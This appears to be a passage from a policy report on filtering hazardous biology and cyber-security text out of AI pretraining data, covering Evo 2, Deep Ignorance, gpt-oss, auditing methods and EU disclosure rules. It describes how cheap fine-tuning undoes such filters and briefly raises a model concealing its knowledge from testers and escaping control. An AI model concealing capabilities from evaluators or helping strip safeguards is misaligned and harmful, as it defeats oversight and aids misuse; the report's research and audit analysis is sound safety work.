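| Virulence in mice | – | – | 0.46 | about 0.26 |

Fine-tuning brought Evo 2's performance close to that of ESM-2, a protein model whose developers had not removed these viruses from its training data. The probe did nearly as well without fine-tuning, which the researchers take as a sign that Evo 2 already contained the knowledge.

The Llama result makes that conclusion less convincing. Llama's only information about genomes came from what people write about them, yet the probe on it reached about two-thirds of Evo 2's score for mutation effects. Much of the probe's success must therefore have come from the laboratory results used to fit it. Evo 2's remaining advantage could come from general biology, because a mutation that ruins a bacterial protein may ruin a viral one for the same reason. Excluding viruses from the training data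 would not remove that kind of knowledge.

Matching ESM-2 is also less impressive than it sounds, because ESM-2 does poorly on viral proteins compared with other protein models, as Maiwald and colleagues note. The virulence correlation explains only about a fifth of the variation between strains, and it comes from each model's best-performing layer, which inflates the results for both.

In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a summary for general readers, the researchers Wei, Siegel and Henderson call Evo 2's abilities too modest and unreliable to be easily weaponised.

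### A comparison with unfiltered twins

In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) also fine-tuned Evo 2 and recovered some of the capability lost by excluding viruses. Neither study could determine how much of the loss was recovered, because nobody had trained a version of Evo 2 with the viruses included.

Maiwald and colleagues solved this problem by training protein models in pairs, one with viral proteins and one without. The exclusion was precise. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations (uncertainty range 13% to 60%), and 99% as much for other proteins. The text filters for medicine and biology did far more damage to neighbouring subjects than this exclusion did.

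The protection was also cheap to remove. Fine-tuning on the excluded proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance, for less than $80 in computing time for the largest model. The filtered language models in Deep Ignorance still trailed their unfiltered counterpart after fine-tuning, but the two results aren't directly comparable. The attack on the protein models used the data that the filter had removed, which is mostly public, whereas anyone attacking a text filter has to find and select the right documents.

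The loss varied widely between viruses. Among families with enough test sequences to measure, retroviruses, which include HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the largest model's loss in sequence prediction. For the family that includes influenza, predictions of mutation effects barely changed. Perhaps the unfiltered model had learned little about influenza that it couldn't also learn from other proteins. Removing exactly the right data therefore did not guarantee removing the corresponding ability.

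It is debatable how much this matters today. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, judge the present risk from Evo 2 to be low even after fine-tuning, because other public models already do better on the relevant tasks. They are more worried about future models. In a small case study they describe, an engineer with no biology background used an AI coding agent to repeat the partial recovery over a weekend, although the improvement on viruses outside the training set was not statistically significant. Most developers have no such safeguard to undo. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts the Evo models among only a handful of biological design tools that have any.

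### Restricting the data itself

If anyone with the excluded data can undo the filter, the obvious next step is to control who gets the data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for newly created data. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Level 1 covers the sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes, almost exactly what Evo 2's developers left out. The higher levels mostly concern experiments that connect a virus's genes to its behaviour. Level 4, the strictest, covers variants from potentially pandemic families that spread more easily, cause worse disease or escape immunity better than known natural strains.

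Researchers would work with especially sensitive data inside secure computing environments, sending in their code and taking out only results that someone had checked. Health researchers already use patient records this way, though not for training large AI models. The proposal would lift the restrictions on a pathogen during a significant outbreak, when sharing data quickly can save lives.

The economics favour this approach. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts protein structures, cost about $1 million in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 now. The database it learned from cost about $12 billion and took decades of laboratory work. Coding agents can make the training even cheaper, but they can't replace the experiments. Maiwald and colleagues' own models provide some further support. They mostly lost ability on the viral families that the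 filter had removed and kept it on the others, which suggests that a model needs data from a family to become good at predicting it.

Data that is already public can't be withdrawn, so the proposal would not make Evo 2's exclusion any harder to reverse. Permitted data can also restore some of the ability that filtering removes. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, it recovered 63% of the lost performance on one set of viral mutation tests and 33% on another. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. They assume that experimental measurements are especially important for dangerous abilities, but some models predict from a virus's sequence alone how well it will thrive. If models can generalise well enough from sequences, the levels would need to be revised.

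### Why cyber security text is harder to separate

Suppose a security notice explains that a program copies a user's message into memory without checking its length, so a long message can overwrite other data. The program's maintainers need that explanation to fix the flaw, and customers need it to decide how urgently to update. An attacker can use it to break into systems whose owners haven't updated yet. Because they all use the same explanation, a developer can't filter it out for attackers without also removing it for defenders.

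More than half of the WMDP questions concern cyber attacks. Li and colleagues also collected text on offensive security, partly by searching for terms such as "fuzzing", "dynamic analysis" and "red team". These terms don't reliably indicate malicious intent. Fuzzing means feeding a program lots of unusual input to see what breaks, and software companies routinely do it to their own products. A red team is a group that an organisation asks to attack it as a test.

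The researchers narrowed the collection with a rating from 0 to 10. A text counted as offensive only if it gave enough technical detail for a reader to carry out an attack. Textbooks and code about offensive techniques did not count if they lacked that detail.

This is a sensible attempt at a boundary, but it separates texts by how detailed they are, and defenders need details too. Someone who has repaired a flaw often has to reproduce the attack to check the repair. A strict filter would therefore remove some of the most useful defensive writing. A lenient filter would leave many texts that each fall a little short of complete instructions, and a capable model might combine them.

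General programming is an even bigger obstacle. Finding a security flaw mostly means reading code carefully and noticing where its author made a wrong assumption, which is also what a good programmer does when fixing an ordinary bug. The problem is weaker in biology, because an AI developer could leave out a good deal of virology and still sell a useful assistant, while few would leave out programming.

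OpenAI's 2025 open-weight models, described in *gpt oss*, illustrate the difference. OpenAI filtered their pretraining data for harmful content, particularly on biosecurity, and reused the CBRN filters from GPT-4o. The same passage lists coding as one of the three main subjects of the training data.

OpenAI addressed cyber risk by testing the trained model. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, its researchers trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could. For cyber security, they used capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The resulting model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" level of risk for both biology and cyber security. This result supported the decision to release gpt-oss in 2025, but it does not show whether a cyber filter could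 work.

Moonshot has said that it cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, one of the few public claims to have tried such filtering. When O'Brien announced Deep Ignorance, someone suggested filtering out hacking and programming to make it harder for an AI system to escape control. He replied that he wanted to find out whether a filter could remove offensive cyber knowledge without harming ordinary software engineering. He thought this might well be difficult, but said he had expected biology to be difficult too.

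Biology, however, is only a partly encouraging precedent for cyber security. O'Brien and colleagues could test their filter on questions about specialised facts, but a cyber filter might remove the facts about known attacks and still leave a model able to find new ones.

### Did filtering work for OpenAI and Anthropic?

O'Brien has contrasted his own results with what he called OpenAI's negative results. After the gpt-oss release, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described the doubts about OpenAI's filter in more detail. He thought the larger gpt-oss model was roughly as capable as OpenAI's closed models o3 or o4-mini, and could see no substantial drop on any biology task. He had hoped that removing virology text would greatly lower its score on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, but it apparently had not.

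Greenblatt guessed that the filter had done very little, but he put the chance of a big effect at about 40%. If OpenAI had passed the training data for o3 and o4-mini through the same GPT-4o filters, he was also comparing filtered models with each other, and their scores would likely be similar however well the filters worked. A proper test would compare gpt-oss with a version trained the same way but with the removed text included.

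Another researcher in the discussion pointed out that OpenAI had not said how much text it removed, how sophisticated the filter was or how much effort went into it. If the filter was weak, its poor results would be little evidence that a strong one must fail.

Anthropic reported modest success with filtering pretraining data in August 2025, but Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at the company, later explained why it had decided against relying on the method for chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that removing only text directly about such weapons had relatively little effect, and that broader filtering gave mixed results. Making it work would probably have meant removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. He also expected models to look up more and more of what they had not learned.

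O'Brien welcomed this account but asked for the evidence behind it. He asked whether Anthropic had used a simple blocklist or a multi-stage filter, and whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects. In his own work, such replacements had prevented most of the damage to general biology knowledge. He also asked whether the tests were textbook-style questions like WMDP or longer tasks designed by experts, and whether Anthropic had run the experiments it described or extrapolated from simpler ones.

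Those questions also apply to the claims about OpenAI, and differences in the tests may explain much of the disagreement. Deep Ignorance found its clearest effect on questions that required recalling specialised facts. A large model could lose many such facts and still do well on a practical test by reasoning from ordinary biology. Both sides could be right about what they measured, but the more pessimistic side's test would be closer to measuring what an attacker needs. Without a matched pair of large models, this is only a plausible explanation.

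A developer could avoid part of the trade-off by offering two versions of a model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* suggests giving the public a filtered model and trusted users an unfiltered one. The developer could make the second by training the filtered model further on the removed material, rather than starting from scratch. O'Brien proposes something similar because only a small group of scientists, he argues, needs dual-use biology. That argument is much weaker for cyber security, where anyone who maintains a website may need to understand how people attack it.

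### Flaws that nobody has written down

A filter can remove only what someone has already written. Suppose a capable model examines the cryptography that protects internet traffic and finds a mathematical weakness nobody knew about. No training document could have described the weakness, so even a filter with perfect recall would not have prevented the discovery. Such a discovery would go further than the experiments with scattered hints, in which a model worked out something the researchers already knew.

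Filtering out the existing research on breaking codes might have made the discovery harder. But modern cryptography is built on number theory and algebra, and a developer who removed those too would lose much of what makes a model good at mathematics.

Most attackers would have more difficulty making such a discovery, because they have weaker models and far less computing power than a leading developer. A filtered open-weight model might be unable to find a new weakness, and filtering could still make it less convenient for users to learn about known ones. That benefit will probably shrink as models improve, and Maiwald and colleagues warn that open-weight models may spread the leading models' dual-use abilities within a few months.

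Discovery should be slower in biology. A model that suspects a flaw in a program or cipher can often test the idea on a computer and try again thousands of times. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that the complexity of cells and bodies makes it hard to predict from genes alone whether a mutation helps a virus spread. Someone usually has to do an experiment to find out. Excluding viral data is therefore more likely to have a lasting effect than excluding text about hacking, provided that the experimental results don't become freely available.

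A newly discovered software flaw can be more dangerous than a published one, because nobody has had the chance to fix it. Copyright filters never face this problem. Content ID doesn't need to catch a song that nobody has recorded before, because the song infringes no recording.

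## Whether outsiders can check a pretraining filter

The disagreement over OpenAI's and Anthropic's filters is hard to settle because outsiders know little about them. Most developers describe their filtering in a sentence or two. Researchers have found serious mistakes in filters when the training data was public, but they can't repeat that work on a closed model. Even an auditor with full access would struggle to show that a filter had missed very little, because hazardous documents are rare. A developer can't safely publish everything it removed, since the list would lead readers to the hazardous material.

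### What developers disclose

O'Brien and colleagues complained in 2025 that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had not explained precisely what they filtered, how, how much, and how they judged the result.

OpenAI has partly answered the first three questions for its gpt-oss models. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) identifies the subject as biosecurity and the filters as ones reused from GPT-4o. In its paper on the models' worst-case risks, OpenAI adds that it cut several biology datasets by about half. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing which datasets they were or how OpenAI chose what to keep. If it halved them at random, every subject in them probably still appeared, but less often. A model might then miss some rare facts but still learn the common ones.

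Descriptions of newer models are no more informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering in its section on training data, and the only target it names is personal information. Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cyber security, so it would be useful to know whether the company tried to remove text about hacking.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists "deduplication and classification" among its filtering methods. Classification could mean sorting documents by quality, language or hazard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in the equivalent section for the next version. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* is more specific about what it filters, but the targets it names are pornography, violence and child abuse material.

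The table compares how the companies describe their training data. A dash means that the description gives no answer.

| Model | What the company filters out | Method | Amount removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge | CBRN filters from GPT-4o | Several biology datasets cut by about half |
| GPT-6 Astra | Personal information, illegal content, piracy sites | Possibly keyword rules, hash matching and classifiers | – |
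| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | Deduplication and classification | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Harmful content, including pornography, violence and child abuse material | Case-by-case filtering | – |

None of these descriptions explains how the company checked that its filter worked, so the 2025 complaint still applies to them. OpenAI told readers more about gpt-oss than about Astra. This may be because gpt-oss has open weights, so OpenAI couldn't rely on monitoring the model's users and had more reason to explain what it had removed.

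Anthropic has published far more about its experimental CBRN filter, including the threshold and the effect on test scores. But it trained the models in that experiment for research, and the results don't show what it removed from Fable 5.1's training data. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, so the model still learned a good deal about the subject, whatever Anthropic removed.

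OpenAI is more open about filtering for copyright than about hazardous text. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company says it uses the US Trade Representative's list of notorious piracy markets to help decide which websites to exclude. Anyone can read that list and dispute the sites on it. The summary names no comparable source for hazardous text and doesn't mention weapons.

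### What researchers found in public training data

The best-known check of a text filter concerns C4, a corpus that Google researchers built in 2019 from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their filter deleted every page that contained a word from a public blocklist of mostly sexual and obscene terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, published by Jesse Dodge and colleagues in 2021, compared versions of C4 made with and without the blocklist.

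The blocklist had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, just under 8%, which is close to the share that the blocklist in Deep Ignorance removed. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by topic. Only 31% fell into groups that were mostly sexual, and other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics.

They also used a program to estimate which dialect each document was written in. By this estimate, the blocklist removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic speakers, but only 6.2% of those in English associated with white speakers. The program was trained on tweets and may have misjudged many web pages, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap is probably too large for such mistakes to explain all of it.

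The filter was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people. Many of these pages were pornographic, but in a sample of removed pages that the researchers read, 36% of those mentioning "gay" and 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" were neither sexual nor offensive.

Nobody could have found this bias from the total amount removed. Dodge and colleagues had to examine the removed pages and ask who had written them. A hazard filter could have a similar bias and might, for example, remove far more of the public health advice written for countries where dangerous infections are common. The published figures for commercial models can't show whether that has happened.

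Researchers have also used public data to find material that a filter missed. LAION-5B, released in 2022 by the German nonprofit LAION, was a list of about 5.85 billion links to captioned images. LAION had scored the images with a safety classifier and published the scores. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory used the scores to select the images most likely to be illegal, then checked those against databases of known child abuse images, mainly with Microsoft's hash-matching service PhotoDNA. In December 2023 he reported 3,226 suspected cases, of which outside organisations had confirmed about 1,000.

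LAION withdrew the dataset. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations. Many of those links were probably dead by then. The new release couldn't change models already trained on the old one.

Thiel's count was a minimum, because hash matching finds only images that somebody has already identified, and many of the original images were no longer online. It still proved that the dataset contained illegal material. An auditor could run a similar test on a hazard filter by searching the retained text for copies of papers that experts consider dangerous. A match would prove that the filter had missed a paper, but a search with no matches would show only that those papers were absent in recognisable form. The same knowledge might remain in a summary or a translation.

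### How many documents an auditor would have to read

To look for other misses, an auditor could read a random sample of the documents that the filter kept. Suppose the sample has n documents and none is hazardous. If a share p of all the retained documents were hazardous, the chance of drawing such a clean sample would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

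(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The miss rate here is the share of *retained* documents that are hazardous, which is much smaller than the share of hazardous documents that the filter missed.

The table applies the formula to the hypothetical corpus used earlier to explain precision. That corpus started with 500 million documents, 250,000 of them hazardous, and the filter kept about 495 million. Reading takes two minutes per document.

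| Sample with no hazardous documents | Upper bound on the miss rate | Hazardous documents that could remain | Reading time |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 1.5 million | 33 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 49,500 | 1,000 hours |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 4,950 | 10,000 hours |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 50 | 1 million hours |

A sample of 1,000 documents with nothing hazardous in it is almost no evidence that the filter worked. An auditor who drew 1,000 documents from this corpus before any filtering would have a 61% chance of getting the same result.

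Showing that the miss rate is below 1 in 100,000 requires checking 300,000 documents, which would take one person about five years of full-time work. Even then, nearly 5,000 hazardous documents could remain in the data. That is far more than in the earlier invented example, where a small model learned a fact from 50 documents and a larger one from four.

An auditor can reduce the work by searching where misses are most likely. Suppose nearly all the misses were among the 1% of retained documents with the highest classifier scores. The auditor could then establish the same limit of about 5,000 misses by sampling only 3,000 documents from that group and finding none hazardous, which would take 100 hours of reading. This depends on the classifier giving missed documents fairly high scores. If it doesn't detect hazardous text in Chinese, for example, that text may be in the other 99%.

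A language model could read all 300,000 documents quickly, but someone would have to measure how often it misses hazardous text, especially the kinds the filter misses. If the model recognised only half the hazardous documents, the upper bound would double.

Wrongful removals are much easier to check for. Reading a random sample of 400 removed documents would take about 13 hours and give the filter's precision to within about five percentage points. Anthropic's researchers read flagged samples in their CBRN experiment, though outsiders would want to choose the sample themselves. The hardest part would be agreeing on which virology papers count as hazardous.

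An auditor with the data and the software could also run the filter again and compare the results. A match would confirm that the developer applied the filter it described, but not that the filter was effective. O'Brien and colleagues needed about a day and a half on 80 high-end processors to filter their corpus. At the same speed, 10 trillion tokens would take about four weeks. OpenAI reports that Astra's training text exceeded 10 trillion tokens.

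### What testing the model can prove

Outsiders can test a finished model without seeing its training data, and for judging risk this may be more useful than inspecting the data, since the developer cares about what the model can do. But a poor score on hazardous knowledge doesn't prove that the developer filtered the data. The developer may instead have used unlearning or trained the model to refuse, the model may be concealing knowledge, or the test may be badly designed. Deep Ignorance found that filtering and circuit breaking looked about equally effective until the models were fine-tuned.

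Fine-tuning is therefore a better test of whether knowledge is missing or merely suppressed. O'Brien and colleagues cite an earlier argument that resistance to many kinds of tampering would be strong evidence that a model truly lacks a capability. They caution that such tests set only a lower limit on what a determined attacker could achieve, because a different attack might work better.

Anyone can run these tests on an open-weight model, but outsiders depend on the developer for access to a closed one. Anthropic gives some external evaluators versions of its models without harmlessness training, which rules out that training as the cause of a poor answer. A good score is also hard to interpret without an otherwise identical unfiltered model for comparison, as the disagreement over gpt-oss showed.

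Researchers audited Content ID by uploading test videos, which gave them a clear result for each one. Someone could try the same with a pretraining filter by publishing invented facts on harmless pages that look like virology, then asking the next model about them. If the model could reproduce the facts, the filter had let the pages through. If it couldn't, the developer might have filtered the pages out or never collected them, or the facts might have appeared too rarely for the model to learn.

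Auditors could check a pretraining filter if developers let them submit documents to it and see its decisions. This would be the closest equivalent to a test upload to a copyright matching system. Auditors could measure the filter's precision and recall on text they chose, including translations and unusual formats, without the developer revealing what it had removed from its own corpus. They would still have to trust that the developer had used the same filter on the real model's training data.

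### Proving what a model was trained on

Sampling has a similar weakness, because a developer could show auditors one corpus and train on another. A cryptographic commitment partly fixes this. Before training, the developer computes a hash of every document and combines the hashes into a single short code, which it publishes or gives to an auditor. If the developer later changes even one document, the code no longer matches, so the auditor can draw samples from a corpus that can't be replaced unnoticed. The code itself reveals nothing useful about the documents.

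The auditor then needs to confirm that the model was trained on that corpus. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed that developers record the training process, including the order of the data and copies of the model saved along the way. A verifier picks a saved copy, repeats the next stretch of training with the declared data, and checks that the result is close to the next saved copy. Small differences are normal because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware.

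Repeating all the training would be very expensive, but a verifier could repeat a sample of it. OpenAI needed 2.1 million processor-hours to train the larger gpt-oss model, so repeating 2% of it would take 42,000. Suppose a developer divided the training into 1,000 segments and used undeclared text in ten of them. A verifier who repeated 20 randomly chosen segments would miss all ten about 82% of the time. Repeating a sample is therefore better at detecting widespread cheating than at detecting a small amount of undeclared text.

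A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that it had trained a model on the committed corpus, and that the corpus had passed a particular filter, without showing anyone the text. Producing such a proof takes far more computation than the training itself, so the method remains impractical for large models.

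Even a perfect proof would show only that the model learned from the declared documents. Someone would still have to judge whether those documents were hazardous. A convincing audit would combine a commitment to a fixed corpus, samples to estimate the filter's errors, repeated training to link the corpus to the model, and tests for hazardous knowledge the model learned despite the filter.

### Why developers can't publish everything they removed

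A public archive of removed documents, like Lumen's archive of copyright complaints, would save an attacker much of the work of finding useful material. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they removed as a precaution.

A more accurate filter would produce a more dangerous list of removed documents. In the hypothetical corpus, one document in 2,000 was hazardous, compared with about one in 22 of the removed documents. Reading the list would therefore be about 90 times as efficient as searching the corpus at random. If the filter's precision were 50%, half the documents on the list would be hazardous. If the classifier's scores were published as well, an attacker could see which documents to read first.

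If a developer published a hash of each removed document, authors could check whether their own work was removed, but anyone could also identify most of the removed documents. Much training text comes from public sources such as Common Crawl, so anyone could hash all those pages and see which ones matched. A lookup service that verified its users and limited their searches would be safer.

Even releasing a cleaned corpus can reveal which items were flagged, because anyone with the original can compare the two. To prevent this, LAION removed tens of millions of mostly harmless links along with the 2,236 suspect ones. An imprecise hazard filter unintentionally hides its targets in the same way, by removing harmless text along with them. But an attacker could run a better classifier on the removed text, which is much smaller than the original corpus.

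Developers can let outsiders check a filter without publishing everything it removed. Researchers can already apply for access to the biology papers behind WMDP, and a developer could offer vetted auditors a sample of its removed text on similar terms. It could also publish counts of removed documents by language, source and broad subject, along with examples of obvious mistakes, like the basketball article in O'Brien and colleagues' published samples. A category as narrow as a single laboratory technique might reveal too much, but "English-language medical pages" would be safe. Counts like these would have revealed much of the problem in C4.

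### Who could appeal

YouTube uploaders can dispute a copyright claim, but a web page's author is not told when a pretraining filter removes the page, and may not know that a developer collected it.

Most authors would have little reason to complain if a filter excluded their pages from the training data, because the pages stay online and some authors would rather not have AI companies use their work. The model's users have more to lose, but they see only a poor answer and can't tell whether a filter caused it.

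Safeguards that work while someone is using a model are easier to challenge than a pretraining filter. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's classifiers block some harmless requests, and a user whose question is blocked has something specific to report. The company has adjusted the classifiers to make fewer such mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch. Life scientists can also apply for access to Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser restrictions. Anthropic can relax those restrictions for one person because the model already has the knowledge. If a filter had kept that knowledge out of the pretraining data, the scientist would have to wait for another model or get the missing papers from a database.

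Appeals over individual documents would achieve little, since one restored page among hundreds of millions would hardly change the next model. Letting people challenge the filter's rules would make more sense. A society of virologists could object to "inactivated vaccine" being on a blocklist, or a public health agency could show that a model performed badly on diseases common in its region. They would need to know roughly what the filter covered, so these appeals depend on the developer publishing at least the filter's categories.

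In its notice on training-data summaries, the European Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they collected and used protected content from a particular website. This disclosure is voluntary and is meant to help people enforce copyright. A scientist also couldn't learn from an answer about a whole website whether a filter had removed one of their papers.

### What European law requires

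The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, including providers of open-weight models, to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, has been able to enforce the duty since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

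Outsiders can learn very little about hazard filters from the template. Providers use it to describe in general terms how they removed illegal content, such as child abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised copies of protected works, but they don't have to disclose details of their internal practices. A manual written for terrorists may be illegal, but an ordinary virology paper isn't, so a company could remove thousands of virology papers without mentioning them in this description.

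In the template, companies also report only the amount of training data left after processing, and only in very broad ranges. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. A company could discard half of its biology text without changing the range it reports.

In its summary for Astra, OpenAI writes only that its measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules, hash matching and classifiers. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin had criticised similar wording in Microsoft's summary a month earlier, because readers can't tell whether the company took the action it describes.

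Compliance has improved from a very low start. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reported that there were still no meaningful summaries for GPT-5, Gemini 3 or Mistral's latest models. By August 2026, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries. The reviewers graded 38 of them, mostly C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. They found only one from a Chinese company, although Chinese developers release many of the strongest open-weight models.

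A developer could get a better grade without telling outsiders more about its hazard filter. AIAL's *Gemma 4* (2026) gave Google's summary 90% for transparency in the section on data processing, which covers the removal of illegal content. The score measures how well Google answered the template's questions, none of which requires it to explain how it filters lawful but hazardous text.

The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice addresses the subject more directly. Companies can voluntarily sign the code to show that they are meeting their duties under the Act. Its safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. The law firm BCLP notes in *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the chapter gives filtering and cleaning training data as an example of a suitable safety measure. Because this is only an example, a company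 can sign the code and rely on other safeguards instead.

Signatories must send the AI Office a safety report before they release a model. *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that the report must cover the risks they identified and what they did about them, and that they must update it as the risks change. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also commits them to recognising the importance of continuously assessing whether their measures work. This gives the AI Office a reason to ask a company that relies on a filter how the filter was tested, which is the last of the four questions O'Brien and colleagues raised.

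The AI Office could therefore see evidence that would be unsafe to publish, which makes it the most obvious candidate to oversee an independent audit. But when it enforces the summary requirement, it will not check whether particular works were in a model's training data. Kyrychenko and colleagues point out that companies' descriptions of their filtering are taken on trust, and that the AI Office verifies them only after someone reports or detects a copyright infringement. A similar approach would work badly for hazard filters, because hardly anyone affected would know there was anything to report.
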